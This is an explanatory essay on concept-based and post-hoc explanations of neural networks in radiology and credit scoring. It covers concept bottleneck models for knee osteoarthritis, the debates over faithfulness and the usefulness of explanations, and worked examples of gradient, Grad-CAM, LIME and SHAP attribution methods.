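# Concept-based and post-hoc explanations of neural networks in medicine and finance

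## Two ways to explain a neural network's decision

An explanation of a neural network's decision is an account, in words, numbers or pictures, of why the network gave its output. Doctors and lenders want explanations because they have to answer for decisions that a network helped them make. There are broadly two ways to provide them. A developer can train a network in the ordinary way and then apply a separate method to explain it, or can build the network so that it reaches its output through steps a person can read. Research on both is called explainable AI.

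A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. In supervised prediction, the developer starts with past cases whose answers are known. A training algorithm runs each case through the formula, compares the output with the known answer, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer fixes the numbers and uses the formula on new cases.

Radiologists use X-rays to grade knee osteoarthritis, the gradual loss of cartilage in the joint, on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 for a normal knee to 4 for heavy destruction of the joint (*Hybrid Ensemble Model for Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*). They look for narrowing of the space between the bones, bone spurs, and sclerosis (hardened, denser bone near the joint surface). A physician may give the same knee different grades at different times, according to *Artificial Intelligence Model Assists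 Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis via Determination of K-L Grade*. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict this grade using 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American collection of knee X-rays and clinical records.

The network computes layers of unlabelled intermediate numbers between the pixels and the grade. Training only reduces the error in the grade, so it doesn't assign one number to "bone spur" and another to "narrow joint space". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to standard training, which optimises prediction and creates no interface for explanation. A loan officer has much the same problem as the radiologist. The inputs to a credit model may be familiar, such as income and missed payments, but the network combines them through thousands of multiplications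 whose intermediate results don't correspond to anything in a loan file.

Even when a network's grades are right, there is reason to examine the numbers behind them, because the network may rely on cues unrelated to the disease. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, used the same collection of knee X-rays to train networks to "predict" whether a patient abstained from beer or from refried beans, and the networks did so with surprising accuracy. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the result to confounding cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Attempts to remove those cues helped only a little, because the networks then picked up others. The problem was easy to spot here because the question was absurd. It would be much harder to spot in a network that graded arthritis partly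 by the make of the X-ray machine.

Many systems need no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give postal code sorting as an example, and argue that explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have minor consequences or long use has validated the system. They argue that explanations are needed when developers could not specify everything that matters. For example, a clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.

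In medicine and lending, an error can do serious harm, a human being has to answer for the decision, and the person it concerns has a claim to reasons. A bad explanation can also do harm. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods for tabular data, warns of explanations that sound plausible but are inaccurate, especially when people use them to contest an adverse decision or to satisfy disclosure rules.

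### One X-ray, explained twice

Suppose a network grades a knee as severely arthritic and the radiologist wants to know why.

In the after-the-fact approach, the developer runs a standard method on the finished network and lays a heatmap over the X-ray. The warmest colours mark the areas that contributed most to the output. *OA-HybridCNN (OHC)* includes a typical pair of these heatmaps. The warm colours spread evenly over a healthy knee but concentrate over the joint space and bone spurs of an arthritic one. The paper presents these heatmaps as proof that the model is effective.

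A heatmap cannot prove which feature a network used. *Mask of Truth* reports experiments in which researchers covered parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. They warn that, with photographs of the eye, a network could focus on the correct region without using the correct feature. Rudin (2018) makes the same point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* with a photograph of a husky. The heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were essentially the same, so they could not explain why the network preferred one label to the other. Likewise, a heatmap that highlights the joint space is consistent with a network that responds to the width of the gap or to some quirk of the exposure in that part of the picture. If the radiologist suspects the quirk, she can ignore the grade, but she cannot enter a correction through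 the map.

Koh and colleagues took the other approach. Their network first predicts ten findings that radiologists use: bone spurs and sclerosis, each at four sites around the joint, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer side. It then computes the grade from those ten scores alone. A radiologist can read the scores, and if she sees that a supposed bone spur is only an image artefact, she can change that score and the grade updates. She can also change a score to find out whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis with a normal joint space.

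Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that radiologists need this sort of vocabulary because they need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. But someone had to annotate the findings for every training X-ray, and the list is incomplete. Koh and colleagues dropped eight findings that were absent from at least 95% of the training images, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, so a radiologist who notices such a deposit will not find it on the list.

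Both methods explain how the model reaches its prediction, not what causes disease in the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany severe arthritis without causing it. A swelling score can still help a model predict the arthritis grade, and correcting a wrong score can improve the prediction, even though making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis.

### Terms, and two distinctions that cross

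A *concept* is a property that people in a field name and reason with, such as "joint space narrowing" in medicine or "high debt for income" in lending. An *attribution* is a score for how much an input feature or image region contributed to an output. The heatmap above is a *saliency map*, which shows attributions drawn over an image.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after training. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies these methods' reliance on auxiliary approximations, rather than the model's own computation, as a basic limitation. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that someone can also deliberately train a model so that post-hoc methods miss its real logic.

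An *intrinsically interpretable model* is one whose designers intend its structure to show how it reached its output. Rudin, who uses the term "inherently interpretable", thinks no all-purpose definition is possible, but that such models usually obey some constraint on their form that makes them useful to somebody or fits what people know about the domain. The designers' intention doesn't prove that a model is interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which language models weight parts of a text. Some researchers treated the weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

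Such a test has to establish *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a simple rule that uses race could reproduce the model's predictions quite accurately while falsely describing how the model makes them.

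Rudin goes further and argues that every post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that approximation loses information, but they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and say researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. This milder view seems right. Doctors already use imperfect tests, and they can do so provided they know roughly how often and where the tests fail. Nobody can yet give them that information for most explanation methods.

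An unfaithful but plausible explanation matters most when the model is wrong, because it may persuade the user to follow the incorrect output, which is called *over-reliance*. Explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, some of which found that explanations made people follow a model more whether or not it was right, while others found that explanations reduced over-reliance.

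An explanation of a neural network's decision can be added after training or built into the network's design, and it can use either input features or concepts. All four combinations are possible, though discussions of the subject often treat the two distinctions as one.

| | In input features | In concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **After training** | Saliency map: heat over the regions of an X-ray that contributed to the grade | Post-hoc concept test: how strongly a finished network's grade responds to "bone spur" |
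| **By design** | Additive model: a credit score that is a sum of separate terms, one for each input | Concept bottleneck model: ten findings first, then a grade computed from them |

The additive model is the simplest of the four. Its score has the form b + h₁(income) + h₂(missed payments) + …, where b is a constant and each h is a function of one input, so a reader can see how much each input raised or lowered the score. This form suits a loan application but would be useless for the pixels of an X-ray, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

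A post-hoc concept test uses a radiologist's concepts to explain a network that was not trained to use them. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes the best-known version, TCAV, which finds a direction among the network's intermediate numbers that corresponds to the concept and measures how the output changes along it. However, the network may not have learned the concept well. Koh and colleagues tried to recover their ten findings from an ordinary network with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a concept's score from the intermediate numbers. The probe's scores correlated with the radiologists' at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 for networks trained on the findings. Even with a good probe, a radiologist would not know how to change the bone spur score without changing anything else.

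The two columns of the table overlap. In a concept bottleneck model, the part that turns pixels into findings is itself an ordinary opaque network, so one could use a saliency map to explain the bone spur score. For this reason, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use the term "selective interpretability" in *What's in the Bottle?*. The columns are also more alike in lending than in radiology, because many inputs to a credit model are already things a loan officer reasons with.

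### What each kind of evidence can show

Some tests of explanations don't involve people. For example, a researcher can delete the features that an attribution method scores highest and check whether the output changes as much as it should. This gives evidence about faithfulness, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. The test cannot show that an explanation helps people make better decisions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared the usual faithfulness scores of attribution methods for images with a measure of how useful the methods were to people, and found no correlation.

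Baer and colleagues ran a cleaner test by controlling how correct each explanation was. They showed 200 people line graphs with highlighted stretches and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. For some participants the highlights matched the true basis of the classification completely, and for others they matched it by only 85, 70 or 55%. Correctness affected how well people predicted, with average accuracy falling from 69% with perfect highlights to 54% and 53% in the two worst groups, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But perfect highlights helped only some people. Of the 51 who had them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Asking people whether they understand is also no substitute for testing them, since 40% and 37% of the two worst groups agreed that they understood how the AI works.

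Conversely, a user study can show that an explanation is useful without showing that it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight gave a false description of the model.

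Simulated corrections fall somewhere between the two. Koh and colleagues used a computer to replace the model's predicted findings with the recorded ones, then measured the resulting error in the grade. This shows how well the model responds to correct information, but not whether a busy radiologist would spot the wrong finding or correct it accurately. Koh and colleagues say that answering those questions would take more careful human studies.

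In the same paper, Koh and colleagues prove that, given ample training data, a bottleneck model has less avoidable error than a standard model when the concepts are few relative to the inputs and less noisy than the answers. The proof assumes linear relationships and normally distributed inputs, so it gives reason to expect the same advantage in a deep network that reads X-rays but doesn't guarantee it.

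Doshi-Velez and Kim divide studies with people into experiments where experts do their real work and experiments where lay people do a simplified task. The simplified kind is cheaper, allows more participants and isolates general effects of an explanation's form, but results from volunteers looking at line graphs may not apply to an experienced radiologist. Both kinds are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, tested their explanations on people. Their search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it surely missed some, but they note that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

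Lenders give reasons to the people they refuse, which is a kind of evidence that medicine mostly lacks. A refusal letter shows what the lender told the applicant, but only someone with access to the model can check whether the stated reason is the one that lowered the score.

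## Arguments about what an explanation should do

Whether a test counts for or against an explanation depends on the explanation's purpose, which researchers disagree about. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them. Rudin argues that where the stakes are high, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Both criticize explanations that merely look informative, but a heatmap that meets one of their standards can fail the other.

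### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Orgad and colleagues use "insight" for anything that interpretability research finds out about a model, such as how it represents its inputs. They use "action" for a decision that serves a goal outside interpretability research and that someone would not have made without the insight. For example, a radiologist might learn that a network graded a knee as severely arthritic because of a high bone spur score. She looks again, sees an artefact and overrides the grade. Her override counts as an action only if she would not have made it without that insight.

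They rate research on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action they propose. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions score high. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. One of their examples that scores high on both is a study of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, from which researchers extracted new chess concepts that human players could learn. Other researchers propose precise actions but never test them.

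Validation is very important because the definition of an action includes bad decisions as well as good ones. A radiologist who abandons a correct diagnosis because of a misleading explanation has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, which counts as an action.

It also matters who has to act. Orgad and colleagues match five audiences to the actions open to them:

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
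|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts, such as radiologists | Check the model's reasoning; refine their own workflow | Explanations in terms of the field's own features |
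| End users | Trust or override an output | A general reason in plain terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The entry for domain experts restates the claim that a radiologist needs clinically relevant features, not pixels. Orgad and colleagues cite no study of radiologists, so by their own standards the claim is concrete and unvalidated. It is also too strong if taken literally. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone.

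Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, work out how to measure an explanation's effect on decisions. In their main example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. She scores 1 if she orders it and the disease is present, 0 if she orders it and the disease is absent, and a fixed amount in between if she leaves the patient alone. She sees the patient's data x, the model's prediction ŷ and an explanation z, which a computer has calculated from x and ŷ. Write R for the best average score that an ideal reasoner could achieve with given information. They prove that

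R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

so the explanation is worth nothing to the ideal reasoner. The reason is simple: z comes entirely from x and ŷ, so it cannot contain anything about the patient that they did not. Real physicians are not ideal reasoners, and an explanation may help them use information that was in front of them all along. Its value therefore depends on what the reader would have missed without it.

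This suggests first checking whether there is anything to gain. Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays, and set the score for no biopsy at 0.5. They estimate that perfect use of the available information would raise the physician's score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what she could score by treating every patient alike, so there is some room for an explanation to help. The next step is to compare the decisions of people who receive the explanation with those of people who don't. The argument from action depends on this comparison because it defines an action by reference to what would have happened otherwise. Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness are a poor substitute. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study that found no correlation between such ratings and the explanations' influence.

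Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. Because this result is an average over many tasks, explanations may still help with some of them, such as reading chest X-rays, but it gives no reason to assume that a new explanation method will help before anyone has tested it.

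Some researchers reject usefulness as the test. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responds to a related call for "pragmatic" interpretability with the history of Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, which were useful. Galileo ground Murano glass into better telescope lenses, and the Venetian senators doubled his salary because they could see distant ships hours earlier. He then turned the telescope from ships to the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, whether or not the answers are useful. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his day, and Bau agreed and revised the essay.

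Orgad and colleagues do not dispute the value of such research, but they want the field to keep track of actionability, without requiring every paper to have an immediate use. That seems fair for research. It does not excuse a company from showing that the heatmaps it sells to hospitals are useful, since the company presumably claims that they help doctors make better decisions.

Others hold that safety is the only goal that matters, where "safety" means preventing harmful behaviour by AI systems, such as deception. Some of them see better performance as a problem, because research that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. Orgad and colleagues answer that their framework centres on human users and so includes both safety and performance. They are stating a different preference more than refuting the objection. Bau also ranks detecting deception below expanding human understanding.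 The safety-only view is awkward in a hospital, because it gives no value to helping a radiologist correct a misread bone spur. Its supporters could widen "safety" to include the patient's safety, but the view would then exclude little.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin's argument has two main premises, which need quite different support.

One argument is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. This is a point of logic, so no experiment could refute it, but it relies on Rudin's definition of an explanation as a separate model that replicates most of the black box's behaviour. Some explanations don't attempt that. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the output to change, such as "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt", and it can be exactly true. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on other grounds,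 for example that the smallest change may differ from person to person. Even a true counterfactual may describe a change that a refused applicant couldn't make.

Logic also cannot measure how wrong an explanation is. Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, so nobody can trust the explanation or the black box. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the tolerable error depends on the use. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are strictly false, but adds that users must remain aware of where and how the explanation departs from the truth. Physicists who ignore friction meet that condition, but users of most explanation methods cannot yet do so.

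*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also points out that interpretable models, like post-hoc explanations, are simplifications. However, an additive credit score is itself the lender's model, so it simplifies the borrowers rather than the model.

The other premise, that interpretable models often lose no accuracy, is empirical. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm produced three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences, with similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The shorter model also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error among 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black-box lending model and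 then explain it. An additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and explained black boxes on the competition's data.

Rudin suggests that we might expect such results because many different models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She calls this collection a Rashomon set and presents the argument as a theory that still needs support.

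The COMPAS comparison is weak evidence because COMPAS is not a neural network, and Rudin says it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows only that a secret formula did no better than three rules. The FICO result is more relevant, but it concerns tables with meaningful columns, where Rudin expects little difference between methods anyway. For images, she relies on networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. All of this evidence is from 2019 or earlier. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that simple models can match complex ones, but say that interpretability sometimes reduces accuracy and that developers should decide case by case whether to accept the loss.

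Rudin's policy proposals are milder than her title. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well, which would still permit a more accurate black box. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. This would provide the evidence most needed to test the empirical premise, a comparison for each application on the same data, with serious effort put into both kinds of model.

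Hatherley and colleagues make the most direct reply to Rudin. They grant that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that doctors can still use them to predict the model's behaviour, make more accurate decisions and justify those decisions. They add that human experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on those experts anyway. The chest X-ray result is good evidence for the claim about accuracy. The comparison with human experts is less convincing, because Rudin proposes using an interpretable model instead of an explained black box, and the faults of human explanations are no reason to prefer the black box.

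### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations for individual patients but draw a different conclusion. They recommend validating models rigorously, both where they were built and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, quotes their analogy with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which randomised trials have shown to be safe and effective even though experts disagree about how it works. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, people should still use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

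*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) takes a similar position and adds that doctors find it hard not to treat a predictive feature as a cause of the disease. A doctor may then trust a bad model because its explanation confirms what she already believes, or dismiss a good one because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge.

Interpretable models also need validation. Mayo recalls a model at Duke University for choosing breast cancer patients' chemotherapy, which doctors began using before anyone had properly validated it. The model failed badly, and Mayo doubts that it was a black box in the usual sense.

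Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They argue that thorough evaluation should be the default, and that developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before paying for a trial. They also reject the comparison of AI tools with drugs. An AI tool may be more like a radiography machine, which only specialists are allowed to operate because the operator has to know how it can fail. They concede that explanations are harder to judge for images, where nobody can tell whether the network recognises the same kidney the doctor does. Health records are easier, since a doctor who learns that glucose and body mass index drove a prediction can judge whether that makes sense.

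Validation alone is least adequate when a doctor disagrees with a model about a single patient. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, describes a hypothetical model that predicts a 73% chance of sepsis within six hours for a patient who looks stable and has normal vital signs. The doctor needs to know whether the model has detected a subtle trend or is relying on a quirk of its training data. Validation can show that about 73% of patients with this score develop sepsis, but not how much her own observations should change the estimate. If the model has already accounted for the normal vital signs, she would be wrong to lower the estimate again because of them. Rudin raises the same problem with COMPAS, which ignores the seriousness of the current crime, a fact that many judges may not know.

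A list of the model's inputs would answer part of the doctor's question. Answering the rest requires a faithful explanation, and Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that current methods can provide one for an individual patient. Supporters of their view need trials showing that patients do better when doctors use the model without explanations, in the populations where hospitals will deploy it. Those who think explanations add something need to include a second group of doctors in the same trials who also receive the explanation.

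### Faithful but useless, useful but unfaithful

A printout of every number in a network would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would not help a radiologist. Orgad and colleagues call understandability "orthogonal" to faithfulness and give a less extreme example. A finding that layers 7 and 9 of a network interact may be correct, but it is not specific enough for a developer who has to debug a failure.

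An explanation may also be faithful and clear but answer a different question from the one people are asking. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who explain an accurate model to learn about what it predicts, such as a disease. Accuracy checks compare the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness checks compare the explanation with the model. Neither shows whether the model works the way the disease does, so even perfect scores on both would not reveal the disease's mechanism. Oh and Jin allow that the explanation can suggest hypotheses, provided outside theory or experiments support them.

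Conversely, suppose a heatmap highlights a lung lesion that a radiologist has overlooked, and she then finds the lesion and changes her report. If the network was really responding to a mark left by the X-ray equipment, the heatmap fails as a faithful explanation but still succeeds when judged by the action it led to.

A radiologist can safely use an unfaithful heatmap if she can check the lesion herself. Someone who wants to change the model has no such protection, so for that purpose Orgad and colleagues do ask for faithfulness. They would test it by altering the components that the explanation identifies and checking that the output changes as predicted. A refused borrower is in a similar position. If she pays off a debt because the lender blamed it, but the model refused her for another reason, she may have spent the money for nothing. Hatherley and colleagues concede the point with the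 example of a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of budget, when the real worry is how the change would affect the manager's own job. The stated reason may be a good one, but finding the money would not change the decision.

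## How post-hoc explanations are computed

When explanation software attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's debt, that result depends on choices someone made in setting up the calculation, and other choices could have produced a different answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so a heatmap or ranking means little to a reader who doesn't know the assumptions behind it. These choices are easiest to see by going through the main methods step by step.

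### Gradient methods

The simplest attribution for an image is a slope. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the network's score S for one class and work out how fast S would change if a pixel x became slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient of S with respect to that pixel. In a linear model, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the gradient for each pixel is just its weight. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image a linear formula approximates it, and the gradients are the weights of that formula. The saliency of a pixel is the size of its gradient:

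M = |∂S/∂x|

In a colour image each pixel has several values, and the method keeps the largest result. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's parameters, but here they stay fixed.

The user receives a map showing where a small change would affect the score most. The map depends on which class score the developer picks. It also omits the sign of the effect, so a bright spot over the joint space could mean that brighter pixels there either raise or lower the arthritis score. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) warns that dropping the sign may be acceptable for ordinary photographs but not in clinical work, where the direction of an effect matters for diagnosis.

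Gradients also fail where a score levels off. Suppose a credit model's risk score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as missed payments go from none to one, and then stays at 1. For an applicant with two missed payments the gradient is zero, so the missed payments get no attribution even though they produced the whole score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of this shape to argue for *integrated gradients*. Their method starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

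IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, i is the index of one input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. With a baseline of no missed payments, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2, the distance from the baseline, gives 1, which is the entire score.

In practice the computer averages the gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact result. The attributions should add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so a developer can check the sum and use more points if it doesn't match.

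The method gives the user a map of positive and negative attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina. The edges of the lesions received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones, a distinction that an ordinary saliency map could not have shown. The researchers inferred that the network was responding to the boundaries of the lesions.

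The most important choice is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. In medical images, however, black can carry information. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of oesophageal manometry, which records pressure in the gullet as an image. Low values can indicate disease because they can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. With an all-zero baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is close to zero in these regions, so they receive little attribution even when they are what the doctor needs to see. Blurred images and random noise can also serve as baselines, but they are unlike the training data, so the network's gradients there may be unreliable.

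Geiger and colleagues instead use a second AI model to generate a healthy version of the same patient's image as the baseline. On three medical datasets, this gave more faithful attributions than the standard baselines. However, any pixel that is identical in the two images gets an attribution of zero. If a network that grades knee arthritis relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray, the healthy version would probably keep the marker, and the map would leave it blank. A developer could catch this by checking the network's score for the healthy version. If the network still grades it as severely arthritic, something outside the altered area must be responsible.

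*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids the choice of baseline by working inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns and record the results in feature maps, coarse grids of numbers that are high wherever a certain pattern occurs.

1. For each feature map Aₖ, compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell, and average over the Z cells to get one weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
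2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
3. Replace negative totals with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and is highlighted. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which is set to 0. The software then stretches the grid over the original image as a heatmap.

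In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, the last convolutional layer has a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, so a radiologist may be unable to tell whether the map highlights a narrow joint space or a bone spur beside it. A developer can choose an earlier layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps then distinguished less well between classes. They discard negative values because those regions probably belong to other objects in the photograph, such as a dog when the map is for "cat". This makes less sense for a knee, where a healthy-looking joint space is evidence against severe arthritis that the radiologist would want to see.

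### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods change the input substantially and record how the output changes. They don't need access to the network's internal numbers, so they also work on a model that a lender has bought from someone else.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced *LIME*, which fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For an X-ray, the software first divides the image into patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out and runs the network on each. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the original,

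π = exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally, it fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output from the patches present, counting the close copies most and using no more than K patches. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

LIME gives the user a short list of features or image patches, each with a positive or negative weight. In an example by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They also used LIME to explain a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. Among the words with the most weight were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. A developer could use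 this finding to clean the training data.

The width σ strongly affects how much each copy influences the fitted formula. A copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.018 when σ is 1 and 0.37 when σ is 2, about twenty times as much. The number of patches, the way the software draws them and the limit K also affect the list. Because the copies are random, two runs can differ, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions against overlooking the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. Some behaviour can't appear in the list. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a label no selection of patches could explain because the tone covers the whole picture.

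*SHAP*, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, shares out a prediction among the features with a formula from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Take an applicant whose predicted risk of default is 0.60. With invented figures, suppose the prediction would be 0.20 if the model knew nothing about her, 0.35 if it knew only her debt, and 0.30 if it knew only her income. Knowing both raises the risk by 0.40, but the contribution of each feature depends on which one the model learns first:

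| Order | Added by debt | Added by income |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then income | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.175 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 0.40. For any set of features F, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

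where v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The user receives a list of signed contributions that, added to a base value of 0.20, give the prediction of 0.60. The total doesn't determine how to divide it, since 0.40 for debt and nothing for income would add up just as well. On its own, debt raises the risk by 0.15, and income raises it by 0.10. The remaining 0.15 arises only from the combination, and the Shapley formula splits it equally, giving debt 0.225 and income 0.175. If "unknown" means replacing the applicant's figure with a typical one, then giving her a typical debt would lower the risk from 0.60 to 0.30, which is a larger drop than debt's share of 0.225.

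The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit among features that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that a feature which never changes the prediction gets no credit and that two interchangeable features get equal credit. Other methods satisfy different lists. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two numbers, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Suppose the first is income and the second is savings. Integrated gradients credits the whole score to income, while the Shapley formula credits half to each. The researchers call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". It is less subjective for an applicant who wants a higher score, because more savings wouldn't raise it.

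Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, and thirty features have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's main shortcut, Kernel SHAP, samples some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does. They prove that one set of weights, which counts the smallest and largest subsets most heavily, recovers the Shapley values, whereas LIME's usual weights do not.

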